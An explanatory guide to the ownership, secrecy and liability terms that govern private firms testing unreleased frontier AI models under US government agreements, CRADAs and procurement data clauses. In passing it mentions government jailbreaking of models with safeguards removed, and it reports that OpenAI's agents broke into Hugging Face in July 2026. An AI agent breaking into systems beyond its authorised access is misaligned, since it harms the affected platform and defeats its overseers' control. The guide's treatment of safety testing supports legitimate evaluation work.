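# Ownership, confidentiality and liability terms when private firms run their own AI safety tools on frontier models

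## The parties, the tool and the rights at stake

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A market of private firms and nonprofits has grown up around these developers, building software to test the models, monitor them while they work, or contain them when they misbehave. Much of this testing happens on products that anyone can buy. Testing a non-public model, meaning a model or version that its developer has not released, is harder because the testing firm needs someone's permission to run its own tool on it. One way to get permission is through a government institute that already has access, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States or the AI Security Institute in Britain.

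CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Since 2026 it has had a third name, which is the title of its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It signed the agreements described below under the two older names.

When a firm runs its own tool on another company's secret model, the parties often wait too long to settle who owns the results and who owns the tool once the work has improved it. The same is true of what the firm may reuse, publish or sell afterwards, and of who pays if the test causes damage.

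### An invented example

Suppose a testing firm owns a monitoring program and 500 test tasks, all built with its own money. Each task gives a model a problem and includes a rule for scoring what the model does. A government institute hires the firm under a $2 million contract to run the tool on a developer's unreleased model. During the work, the firm adds an alert module to its program, sees the model fail in unexpected ways, and writes 200 new tasks to probe those failures. When the contract ends, the firm wants to publish its findings and sell the improved program to a second developer.

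Who owns "the work" is a separate question for each of its parts, because they have different origins and can have different owners. There are at least six parts: the original program, the improvements to it, the test tasks, the model's outputs, the findings, and what the firm's staff remember. Even the owner of a part may have promised not to use it.

### Three contracts and the gaps between them

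Up to three agreements connect the parties. The developer and the institute agree on who can access which versions of the model, for how long, and under what confidentiality terms. The institute and the firm agree on payment and deliverables, and the government usually takes some rights in what it pays for. The firm and the developer may also sign a direct agreement, such as a short confidentiality agreement or a full testing contract, or they may sign nothing.

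Three instruments recur in all of these. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) limits whom a party may show information to and what the party may do with it. People tend to forget the second limit, but a ban on use is what would stop the invented firm from building a product on what it learned. A licence is permission to do something the owner could otherwise forbid, without any transfer of ownership. Its value depends on what purposes it covers, how long it lasts and whether the holder may extend it to others. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, but only from the claims it names, and it is worth no more than the promisor can pay.

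A right granted in one contract can be missing from the next because a contract generally binds only its parties, and nobody can pass on a wider permission than they hold. Suppose the institute's contract lets the invented firm publish after a review period, but the developer gave the institute access on condition that no details of the model go public without the developer's consent. The institute had no right to publish those details without consent, so it could not give the firm that right. Similarly, the developer can allow the firm to keep its transcripts and build on them, but it cannot waive a licence that the government holds in the alert module. A developer's safe harbour, or promise not to sue, for the institute's good-faith testing may or may not extend to the institute's contractors.

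A firm that works only through the institute might have no contract with the developer. The developer then could not sue the firm for breach of contract, but the firm could still be liable under US trade secret law if it used a secret knowing that it came through someone with a duty to protect it. The firm would also have no promises from the developer. The usual fix is a flow-down, a duty in one contract that the parties must copy into the contracts below it, though flow-downs pass on duties more reliably than permissions.

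### Four kinds of protection

Copyright arises automatically when a person writes down something original. It protects the expression, such as code or the wording of a task, but not the underlying idea, method or fact. A competitor can therefore learn how the monitoring program works and write its own code for the same method without infringing copyright. Employers normally own the copyright in what their employees write on the job, but freelancers often keep theirs until they sign it over. If the firm hired freelancers to write its tasks, it may not own the copyright in them.

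A patent covers a new and non-obvious invention, and it holds even against someone who later invents the same thing independently. It takes effect only once granted and normally expires 20 years after filing. US courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, which excludes much software. A firm that discloses an invention, including by publishing it, has a year to file for a US patent, but under European patent law it must file before disclosure, with narrow exceptions.

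Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Protection requires no registration and has no fixed term, but it ends when the information becomes public. It does not stop others from discovering the same information by honest means.

Contractual restrictions are promises, and they can cover things that no intellectual property right covers, such as the fact that a model failed a certain test. Their weakness is that they generally bind only those who agreed to them.

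| Asset in the invented example | Copyright | Patent | Trade secret | Contractual restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | Yes, in the code | Possible, for a new method | Yes, if the code stays secret | None at the start, unless the firm accepts some |
| Improvements (the alert module) | Yes, in the new code | Possible | Yes, perhaps mixed with the developer's secrets | Government contract and any developer NDA |
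| Test tasks (500 old, 200 new) | Yes, in wording and code | Unlikely | Yes, often the main protection | Light on the 500, heavy on the 200 |
| Model outputs | Doubtful in the US, which requires a human author | No | Probably the developer's | Heavy |
| Findings | In the report's wording, not in the facts | No, though a new fix might qualify | Possibly, the developer's or the firm's | Usually decisive |
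| What staff remember | None in memory itself, but copying from memory is still copying | No | Yes for specific secrets, no for general skill | NDAs and employment terms |

The rights to the 200 new tasks are the hardest to settle. The firm's staff wrote them, so the firm probably starts out with the copyright. But each task reveals something about how an unreleased model fails, and the developer can argue that this is its confidential information. The firm could therefore own the tasks and still be unable to show them to the second developer. Publishing them could also make them less useful as tests, since a model that has trained on a task no longer gives a fair result on it.

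If the firm keeps no dated copy of the original program from before the contract, it will struggle to show later which lines are pre-existing material and which the government paid for. What staff remember is even harder to sort. An engineer who has become better at designing monitors may use that skill for the next client but may not reuse the particular prompt that defeated the first developer's model, and much of what the engineer learned falls somewhere between the two.

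### What is public about the government's agreements

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that set up access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST did not release the memorandums, and a spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Some results became public the following year, when NIST (2025) described work in which CAISI and its British counterpart found security issues in both companies' systems. The companies published posts on the improvements that followed.

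On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In the announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST also said that earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated" to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. It did not name the partners, but they are probably OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed memorandums in 2024.

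NIST wrote that evaluators "from across government" may take part in the testing, and it did not mention private contractors. The agreements may still allow them. CAISI's mandate includes voluntary agreements with private "developers and evaluators", and in March 2026 it partnered with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). A private firm should ask NIST to confirm in writing that its staff count as permitted evaluators before it plans around that assumption.

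CAISI's budget is also a constraint. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The hypothetical $2 million contract would use up a fifth of that. The same article reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. According to two former government officials cited there, the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

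The 2024 memorandums do not appear to be public, and NIST announced the 2026 agreements without publishing them. The texts may be released later, so a firm should ask CAISI for the current terms rather than assume they are secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing.

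### Executive Order 14409 and its "trusted partners"

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opened a second route to unreleased models in June 2026, separate from CAISI's agreements. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The government identifies these models by a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers who join can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They also work with the government to choose which partners get early access.

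The order requires "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves their content to the framework. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a firm left out of the process could not rely on the order itself to sue for inclusion.

It is unclear whether a testing firm could become a trusted partner. The order's stated purposes are secure innovation and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and it does not mention outside testers. There are no public criteria for the status, though the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish some. The status already matters commercially. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, access to one of them, Claude Mythos 5, was at first restored only to government-designated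 trusted partners, whose names remain secret.

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but chose not to publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the document is supposed to set out the confidentiality and intellectual property terms. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who accesses them, and that companies not invited to the White House briefings still lacked information about the framework.

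### The Protect Democracy suit

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, asked for the framework on 7 August 2026 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) says the group is seeking the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture" of the review. It also argues that the secrecy hampers independent evaluators, who cannot know whether their work duplicates or conflicts with federal requirements.

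On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, responding for all four defendants, withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the records. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared, and the government says it withheld them because the names come from confidential customer lists. If so, the selection of partners seems to start from a developer's existing customers, which would not help a firm whose only business with the developer is testing its models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

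The government withheld the framework partly under the FOIA exemption for classified national security information, although a White House official had acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. As of early November, no court ruling on the withholding had appeared.

Even if the suit fully succeeded, much of the gap would remain. The six items in Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) cover the framework and GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but not CAISI's agreements with developers. The suit names the Commerce Department through its export control bureau, not through NIST. Someone would have to file a separate request for CAISI's agreements, the contracts that matter most to the invented firm.

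### Reasoning without the contracts

Direct dealings between firms and developers are about to increase. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire one by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Their contracts will probably stay private too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes current assessments as governed by bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and says developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

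So anyone who wants to know what these deals contain has to work from substitutes. Government templates, including the one NIST uses for its AI consortium, are the most complete, but they show only where negotiations start. Some are also a poor fit for these deals. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, a form for outside parties who submit AI models for evaluation, covers systems that give "non-proprietary" responses and rules out testing for oversight or certification, whereas these deals may involve handing over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. Contract excerpts, such as those OpenAI has published, show real terms, but the developer chose which ones to release.

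Evaluators' own accounts are evidence of what happened in practice. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two independent evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. The groups worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and published a long analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. An outsider can infer that OpenAI let them see the transcripts and did not stop them from publishing, but cannot tell from the analysis whether their contract would have protected them if OpenAI had objected.

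## Which agreement governs the work

The first step is to list every document that binds the firm, including those people may not think of as contracts. In the invented example, the list starts with the $2 million government contract, its statement of work and any amendments. It should also include any NDA with the developer, the secrecy forms that individual engineers signed to enter a secure facility, the terms of service that someone clicked to accept when opening an account with the developer, and the open-source licences on code inside the monitoring program. The firm's agreements with its freelancers should be listed too, because they determine whether it originally owned all of its test tasks.

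For each document, the firm should note who signed it, when, what it covers and whether it mentions any of the others. It should also check that the person who signed for the government had authority to do so. US courts generally do not hold the government to promises from officials who lacked authority, so the firm probably could not rely on an email from a CAISI engineer saying that it can keep its 200 new tasks.

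The firm will not be able to read some of the documents that affect it, including the developer's agreement with the institute and the White House testing framework. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, companies do not have to say whether they took part in a review, so the firm might not know that a model reached the government under the framework. The firm can still ask the institute to confirm in writing that nothing in its agreement with the developer is stricter than the terms it is offering the firm.

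### When the documents conflict

An order of precedence clause ranks the documents within a contract. The usual clause for negotiated federal contracts has long ranked the schedule first (the part with prices and any special requirements), standard clauses lower down, and specifications last. If the invented firm's statement of work says that the firm keeps all improvements, but a standard clause gives the government rights in them, the standard clause will probably prevail. The firm would do better to ask for that term as a special requirement in the schedule. Even then, a contracting officer cannot bargain away a clause that the law requires, and courts read some mandatory clauses into federal contracts that omit them. Because procurement rules were recently rewritten, it is important to check the ranking in the actual contract.

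Appendices need as much attention as the main text. NIST's ordinary two-party template, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), has a research plan in Appendix A and lists exceptions and changes to the terms separately. Someone who reads only the numbered articles could miss a change that reverses one of them.

A clause that ranks one agreement above another cannot settle a conflict between contracts with different parties. If the government contract requires the firm to deliver all its transcripts and the developer's NDA forbids showing them to anyone, the firm cannot comply with both. It needs a written waiver from one side, ideally before it signs the second agreement, while it can still decline to sign.

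When two parties have signed several documents, the latest one often prevails, especially if it contains an "entire agreement" clause that cancels earlier understandings. A firm can lose favourable terms in an earlier side letter this way without noticing.

Flow-downs are meant to prevent some of these conflicts, but they create other problems for subcontractors. If NIST hires a large contractor, which then hires the invented firm, the contractor must pass on NIST's secrecy and data terms, and the firm must pass them on to its freelancers and cloud provider. Since the firm has no contract with NIST, it normally has to pursue any complaint through the large contractor. The firm should insist on seeing the clauses themselves, because a line such as "all prime contract terms apply" binds it to text it has never read. It should also check whether anyone has carelessly replaced "the Government"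 with the large contractor's name in a clause that grants rights, since that change may license the firm's tool to a competitor.

### Routes to a model

The type of agreement decides who pays the firm, and it largely decides which ownership rules apply.

| Route | Who signs | Who pays | What settles ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRADA | A federal laboratory and the firm | Each side bears its own costs, or the firm contributes money | The CRADA, within limits set by statute |
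| Procurement contract | A government contracting officer and the firm | The government | Standard data and patent clauses, plus any special terms |
| Subcontract | The main contractor and the firm | The main contractor | The subcontract, including flow-downs |
| "Other transaction" agreement | An agency with specific legal authority and the firm | Usually the government, sometimes with cost sharing | Mostly negotiation |
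| Grant | An agency and the firm | The government | The grant terms; the recipient usually owns what it makes and the government gets a licence |
| Non-binding memorandum | An agency and, usually, the developer | Normally nobody | Nothing, until the parties sign something binding |
| Direct contract | The developer and the firm | The developer, or nobody | The contract, often through a "work product" clause |

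An "other transaction" is a federal agreement outside the normal categories of contract, grant and cooperative agreement, so most procurement rules do not apply to it. A small firm therefore has room to negotiate but loses default protections. Agencies need authority from Congress to sign one. The Defense Department has broad authority, which could matter because DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the National Security Agency, part of that department, was taking a key role in the voluntary testing programme. A firm that expects to deal with NIST could have to negotiate with a defence agency that uses different standard terms.

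Whether a memorandum is binding depends on its wording, not its title. It can be non-binding in general but contain a confidentiality section that both sides intend to enforce.

CAISI uses different agreements for developers and toolmakers. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed memorandums of understanding with frontier labs, the UK institute and the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing. The memorandums provide for access to models, confidential sharing of results and a waiver of terms of service so that CAISI can jailbreak models (get around their safeguards). The same slide lists METR, Scale AI, RAND, SecureBio and others under cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) and data transfer agreements, which are narrower contracts for handing over data or a model. Those agreements give CAISI access to private benchmarks and proprietary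 data.

NIST lists the waiver as something CAISI receives, so the hypothetical firm should get written confirmation that the waiver covers its own staff before it starts jailbreaking a model.

NIST also lists the "ability to share CAISI-improved benchmarks" among the benefits of the toolmakers' agreements, but it does not say who would receive the benchmarks or who would own the improvements. The invented firm would want to know both before handing over its 500 tasks, since CAISI might rewrite some of them.

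CAISI's partnership with OpenMined is a CRADA too. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the research, which builds on OpenMined's own software, but doesn't give the ownership terms. OpenMined also had less to lose than the invented firm would, because its software is open source.

Procurement is another route, though the clearest recent example involves no secret models. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, NIST published a "sources sought" notice for companies that could host open-weight models, which anyone can download, for CAISI's evaluations. Such a notice lets NIST find out what the market can supply without committing to buy anything.

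### NIST's 2023 consortium template

NIST's most detailed public text on AI testing partnerships is its December 2023 CRADA template for what was then the AI Safety Institute Consortium. Each member signs its own CRADA with NIST. The clauses most relevant to a testing firm cover contractors, results, inventions and other people's licences.

*Contractors (3.4).* NIST may share a member's information with its contractors, but not the member's proprietary information. Contractors may sign separate NDAs, and NIST disclaims liability if a contractor leaks something. This limit on sharing protects a firm that joins as a member, because NIST's contractors may include its competitors. A firm that works as a contractor would need its own NDA, probably with the member, to see the member's proprietary information. If the contractor leaked it, the member would have to seek a remedy from the contractor,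 which may be a small company with little money. The CRADA template that NIST uses at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has a similar clause on contractors' conduct, so this approach is not specific to AI.

*Exchange of results (4.4).* The parties exchange the results of the research. A firm should decide before it starts which of its work will count as a result, because anything it shares with a group of nearly 300 organisations becomes harder to control. The scores from running its program on a shared dataset are obviously results. A scoring rule that an engineer rewrote to make the program work might also count.

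Under the template (4.6), tests of specific models that raise national security concerns need a separate agreement. This is the template's most important limit for the invented firm, because a test of an unreleased frontier model, perhaps with its safeguards removed, would probably need one. The template is good evidence of how NIST has drafted ownership and secrecy terms, but weak evidence of what CAISI's bilateral agreements contain, since those cover work that the template excludes.

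*Inventions and copyright (5.1).* Members dedicate inventions from the consortium's work to the public domain and agree not to enforce copyright. A member could still sell a product containing such an invention, but it could not stop a rival from selling the same thing. It might also own the copyright in new code but be unable to act against someone who copies it. A university or standards body may lose nothing under these terms, but a firm whose main asset is software could have a reason not to join, or at least to keep product development well away from the consortium.

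The same clause recognises that NIST's contractors have a separate right to keep title to their inventions. This presumably reflects the Bayh-Dole Act, the law on patents from federally funded research, which applies to contractors whatever a consortium agrees. A contractor could therefore patent its solution to a problem, while a member working on the same problem would have to give its solution away.

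*Modification and reverse engineering (5.3).* The parties may not modify or reverse engineer one another's contributions. The invented firm would want this protection for its monitoring program, but the ban would also apply to the firm if a developer contributed a model. Ordinary prompting is probably allowed. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further to see what it can be made to do, changes the model and would need permission. Attempts to extract hidden instructions might need it too. The clause is also hard to reconcile with the "CAISI-improved benchmarks" on NIST's slide, since improving a benchmark means modifying it. Either the partners consented or some bilateral agreements differ from the template.

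Clause 7.1 of the CRADA overrides click-through licences, the standard terms that a user accepts by pressing a button. Without it, an engineer who opened an account to run a test could accept a ban on the testing the parties had agreed to. The override should work against a developer that has signed the CRADA, but a developer outside the consortium never agreed to the clause, so its terms of service would still bind the firm.

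The template also provides for a 30-day review before publication and contains an indemnity.

### What became of the consortium

NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium on 29 May 2026. In its Federal Register notice, NIST (2026) said that existing members "may be asked" to sign amendments to their agreements, but in its press release it said they must. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agency had sent draft amendments to every original member with an active CRADA by late July and expected work to resume in earnest in August.

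The FAQs give two of the current terms. A member may describe its participation only in a fixed paragraph, which includes the statement that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium, so the invented firm could not advertise its program as tested by NIST. Each member must also name in its CRADA everyone who contributes, even informally or briefly. New staff cannot take part until NIST returns a signed amendment naming them, so a firm that brings in a freelancer for a week to write test tasks could breach its agreement.

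The treatment of national security work has also changed. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May notice, any such research would be done in separate groups. NIST would choose the participants at its sole discretion, add security requirements, and settle the rules for classified work only after the launch. That seems to bring some of the work that clause 4.6 excluded closer to the consortium, though the terms did not yet exist. None of the six task groups that NIST described in July is for testing a particular developer's unreleased model. Most work on methods, draft standards or documentation.

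It is unclear how much of the 2023 text survives. As of October 2026, NIST was offering the consortium template to "qualifying applicants", so a firm has to apply before it can compare the clauses. It should keep its application general, because NIST does not treat anything in a letter of interest as proprietary. Although it concerns food testing rather than AI, NIST's *FNS Consortium CRADA*, a 14-page template for a consortium launched this year, also shows how NIST now drafts such agreements.

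### What the CRADA statute requires

The template's terms are much less favourable to inventors than the law behind it. Under *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a* of the U.S. Code, the laboratory must let a partner keep title to any invention that the partner's employees make alone. In return, the partner normally gives the government a permanent, royalty-free, non-exclusive licence to use the invention, or have others use it on the government's behalf, for research or other government purposes. If the hypothetical firm patented its alert module under an ordinary CRADA, NIST could let a rival contractor use the invention on a government project, but the rival would need the firm's permission to sell it to a developer.

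If a laboratory employee helped to make the invention, the partner gets an option on an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use, and the government keeps its own licence. In exceptional circumstances, such as an unmet health or safety need, the government can require the partner to license others.

The template's public-domain rule is probably lawful for members' own inventions, because under the statute a partner "may retain" title and can therefore agree not to. If the rule also covers laboratory inventions, it is harder to reconcile with the option on those inventions, since nobody can hold an exclusive licence to something in the public domain. Perhaps NIST treats members as having given up the option when they sign. A firm negotiating its own CRADA should start from the statute. If NIST offers the consortium wording, the firm can point out that, by default, the law lets it keep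 its inventions.

The statute covers inventions in detail, and copyright and test data in much less detail. The 200 new tasks are mostly text and code that would be difficult to patent, so their ownership under a CRADA depends almost entirely on the agreement's wording.

The CRADA statute has two rules on secrecy. The government must not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information it obtains from a CRADA partner, with no time limit. For information that results from the research itself, the laboratory's director may grant protection for up to five years after its development, including exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), if the information would have counted as a trade secret had it come from the partner. A 2021 amendment allows up to 30 years where commercialisation could reasonably take that long, as with nuclear technology. AI test tasks are unlikely to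 qualify for the longer period, but five years should be enough because new models quickly make old tests obsolete. Since the director can decide whether to grant this protection, the firm should get a commitment to the full five years written into the CRADA.

Which rule covers the 200 tasks depends on who wrote them. If the firm's staff wrote them alone and gave them to NIST in confidence, the rule without a time limit probably applies. If NIST's staff wrote some of them, those tasks look more like research results, which have only the discretionary protection. Dated drafts with authors' names would help show who wrote each task.

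Both rules depend on having a CRADA. A developer that gives NIST a model under a memorandum cannot assume the rules apply, and would have to rely on its own agreement and on general law such as FOIA's exemption for confidential business information. The same caution applies to data transfer agreements, because the reference version NIST wrote for its ARIA evaluation programme cites other statutes as its authority.

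### The example under both routes

The invented firm's $2 million contract could not be a CRADA. Under the statute, a laboratory can contribute staff, services, equipment and intellectual property to an outside partner, but not money. The statute also excludes procurement contracts from the definition of a CRADA.

Suppose the firm instead joins the consortium on the 2023 terms. It pays its own costs and keeps the original program and the 500 tasks. If it marks them clearly as proprietary, NIST should not pass them to its contractors. If the firm builds the alert module as part of the consortium's research, any invention in it goes to the public domain and the firm cannot enforce its copyright in the code. The firm may sell the improved program to the second developer, but that developer and the firm's competitors could copy the module from any version they lawfully obtained. The firm could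 avoid this by building the module with its own money and outside the agreed research plan, and by keeping records that prove it.

In this version of the example, the 200 tasks would probably never be written. Clause 4.6 would put the test of the unreleased model under a separate agreement, which would determine who owns tasks written after seeing the model fail. A firm that joined the consortium hoping to access an unreleased model would still have to negotiate that separate agreement, which is the most important one.

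Now suppose the firm is a NIST contractor, as in the original example. It receives the $2 million and normally still owns its original program. The government gets a licence to what the firm delivers, and that licence is likely to be broader for the alert module because public money paid for it. The contract's data clauses set the exact scope. For patents, the U.S. Code's *Bayh Dole Act* (2015) covers contracts, grants and cooperative agreements for research that the government funds at least in part. Under the U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights*, a small firm or nonprofit may choose to keep title to its inventions. The firm could therefore patent an eligible invention in the alert module and charge the second developer for it.

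The firm would probably also own the copyright in the 200 tasks, subject to the government's licence, though the developer's secrecy terms would still restrict their use. The firm would therefore own more as a contractor than as a member.

Some firms will be both consortium members and NIST contractors. The consortium has more than 290 organisations, so NIST could easily hire one of them, and the same engineer might work on the alert module under the contract and also for a consortium task group. Under clause 5.1, the firm would then have to give up its inventions as a member but could keep them as a contractor. The firm should ask NIST to state in both agreements which one governs the module. Until it has that in writing, it should use different engineers and separate code repositories for the two projects.

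## Who owns results and improved tools under a US government contract

A firm that does research for the US government under a procurement contract usually owns the code and text it writes. The government takes a licence to use them, which can be broad enough to make ownership worth little. For example, if the government may give the invented firm's alert module to anyone for any purpose, a competitor could get a copy from the government and sell it to the second developer before the firm does.

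The procurement rules describe these licences as rights in "data", meaning recorded information in any form, including software. The standard clauses cover what the government may do with data, but not which data the firm must hand over. The contract has to list the deliverables separately, because a broad licence is of little use to an agency that has no copy of the data.

### Which version of the rules applies

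Civilian agencies, including NIST, buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The Defense Department has a supplement, the DFARS, which replaces the FAR's data rules with its own. The government has been rewriting both since 2025.

The main civilian data clause is FAR 52.227-14, *Rights in Data-General* (2014). Nearly all agencies now follow a shorter model text instead of the official rules around that clause, under class deviations, which are standing permissions to depart from the FAR. The Department of Energy adopted the model text in its *Part 27* (2026), and OPM, the federal personnel agency, has also told its buyers to use it. The clause itself has barely changed and still carries its 2014 date.

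Larger changes are planned. In June the White House budget office, OMB (2026), announced the first of three batches of formal rules. The second, published on 18 September, would replace much of the civilian system with one modelled on the DFARS, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and the proposal gave no date for a final rule. By then the government had released eight of 12 planned rules, according to WBD's *RFO Round Two* (2026).

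Defence buyers have used a rewritten Defense FAR Supplement since 1 February 2026, under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*. Formal rulemaking is due to follow, according to Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*. Jackson Lewis' *DoD Seeks Contractors’ Input on Major Defense FAR Supplement Overhaul* reports that the department has asked contractors to suggest changes.

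A contract normally keeps the clauses it had when the parties signed it, so the version of a clause online may not be the one that binds the firm. The firm should check the number and date of each clause in its own contract.

### The general civilian clause

Under clause 52.227-14, the government gets unlimited rights in data "first produced in the performance of this contract". It may use, copy, change and publish such data for any purpose, and let others do the same. The alert module and the 200 new tasks fall under this rule because the firm created them while doing the contract work. The rule probably applies even if the firm spent some of its own money on them.

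The rules make an exception for minor modifications to private software but do not define "minor". A small fix that lets the monitoring program read the developer's log files would probably qualify. The alert module adds a new function, so the firm would struggle to show that it qualifies.

The firm needs the contracting officer's written permission before it can assert copyright in new code or new tasks, although articles in scientific and technical journals are exempt. Once the firm has properly claimed copyright in the module, the government no longer has unlimited rights in it. Instead, the government has a permanent, free licence to copy, adapt and display the code, and only the government and those acting on its behalf may use that licence. For software, the licence does not include distributing copies to the public. A rival could still receive the module to do work for NIST, but it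 could not sell the module to the second developer.

Text and datasets get less protection. Even after the firm has claimed copyright, the government's licence to them includes public distribution, so this clause would let NIST publish the written parts of the 200 tasks. The firm would need a separate promise from NIST to keep them secret.

Under the Department of Energy text, officers should generally grant permission to claim copyright when it would improve the dissemination or use of the data. They may refuse if the government mainly intends to use the data internally, or if it decides that limiting distribution is in the national interest. An agency that tests unreleased models could easily rely on either exception. The firm's safest course is to request Alternate IV, an optional version of the clause that gives permission in advance, before it signs the contract.

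The firm has much stronger rights in the original program. It counts as "restricted computer software", meaning software that the firm developed at private expense and that is a trade secret, confidential or under copyright. Under the basic clause, the firm can withhold the program, but it must identify what it is withholding and instead describe the software's functions and performance, without source code or algorithms.

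An agency that wants the program itself needs Alternate III, which gives it restricted rights. The agency can then run the program on the computers it was acquired for, keep backups, adapt the code and share it with support contractors under the same limits. A support contractor could be one of the firm's competitors, so the firm should try to get a say in who has access.

If the firm licenses the program to the public, the agency should normally accept that same licence, as long as it is lawful and meets the agency's needs. The FAR rewrite removed the standard clause for commercial software licences, which is on OPM's list of deletions, so the contract itself has to state the government's rights.

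The 500 old tasks may not be fully protected. Their scoring code is software, but the written problems are not, and the basic definition protects private data other than software only to the extent that the data "pertain to items, components, or processes" developed at private expense. A contracting officer could object that a test task does not describe an item or a process. Alternate I drops this condition and requires only that the data be confidential and developed with private money, so the firm should ask for it.

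If the agency wants copies of the old tasks, Alternate II lets it require the firm to deliver them with limited rights. The government may then show the tasks to outsiders only for purposes that the contract lists. Agencies can add evaluation by non-government evaluators to that list. The invented firm should try to remove that purpose, since those evaluators are likely to be its competitors.

If the government goes beyond its licence, the firm can sue it for money in the Court of Federal Claims, but cannot get an order to stop an infringement of its copyright or patent. The firm also cannot sue another contractor directly for an infringement that the government authorised.

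### The special works clause

A different civilian clause, 52.227-17 on "special works", removes many of the rights the firm keeps under the general clause. The government gets unlimited rights in everything the firm delivers or first produces under the contract. The firm may not claim copyright in new material without permission, and the contracting officer can direct the firm to assign that copyright to the government.

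The firm also may not use, release or publish the new material without written permission, unless the contract provides otherwise. The ban on use is probably the most damaging part for the hypothetical firm, which could not install the alert module for the second developer or run the 200 tasks in its own office to check a later version of its monitor. Under the general clause it could do both, unless the law, another contract term or restrictive markings on data it had received prevented it.

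Agencies use the special works clause mainly for material they want for internal use. Examples in the Department of Energy text include investigatory reports and mission-sensitive software whose release could harm an agency's programmes. A contract to test an unreleased model could fit either description.

The law firm PilieroMazza reads the overhaul as deleting the instruction to use the clause, but the Energy Department's version still has an instruction to insert it in contracts of this kind. A firm with a draft contract can check whether the clause is included by searching for its number.

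If the special works clause is included, the firm does not have to accept it for the whole project. A contract can use different data clauses for different parts of the work, provided it states which clause covers which part. The firm could accept the special works clause for a confidential report on the model and keep the module and tasks under the general clause. It could also negotiate a list of purposes for which it may reuse the new material.

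### The defence rules

The defence rules would apply if the firm contracted with a defence agency, such as the National Security Agency. The traditional clauses are DFARS 252.227-7013 for technical data and 252.227-7014 for software. The rewritten supplement covers both in one subpart and has renumbered at least one related clause, so a recent contract may use different clause numbers.

Under these clauses, the government's licence depends mainly on who paid for development. If the firm paid for all of it, the government gets restricted rights in software and limited rights in technical data. If the government paid for all of it, the government gets unlimited rights. If both paid, the government gets government purpose rights, which let it use the material for any government purpose, including giving it to a rival competing for a government contract. The rival may not use the material commercially.

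Government purpose rights normally last five years from the signing of the contract that required the development, and then become unlimited rights. The parties can agree on a different period, and the invented firm should ask for a longer one if it expects to sell the improved program for many years.

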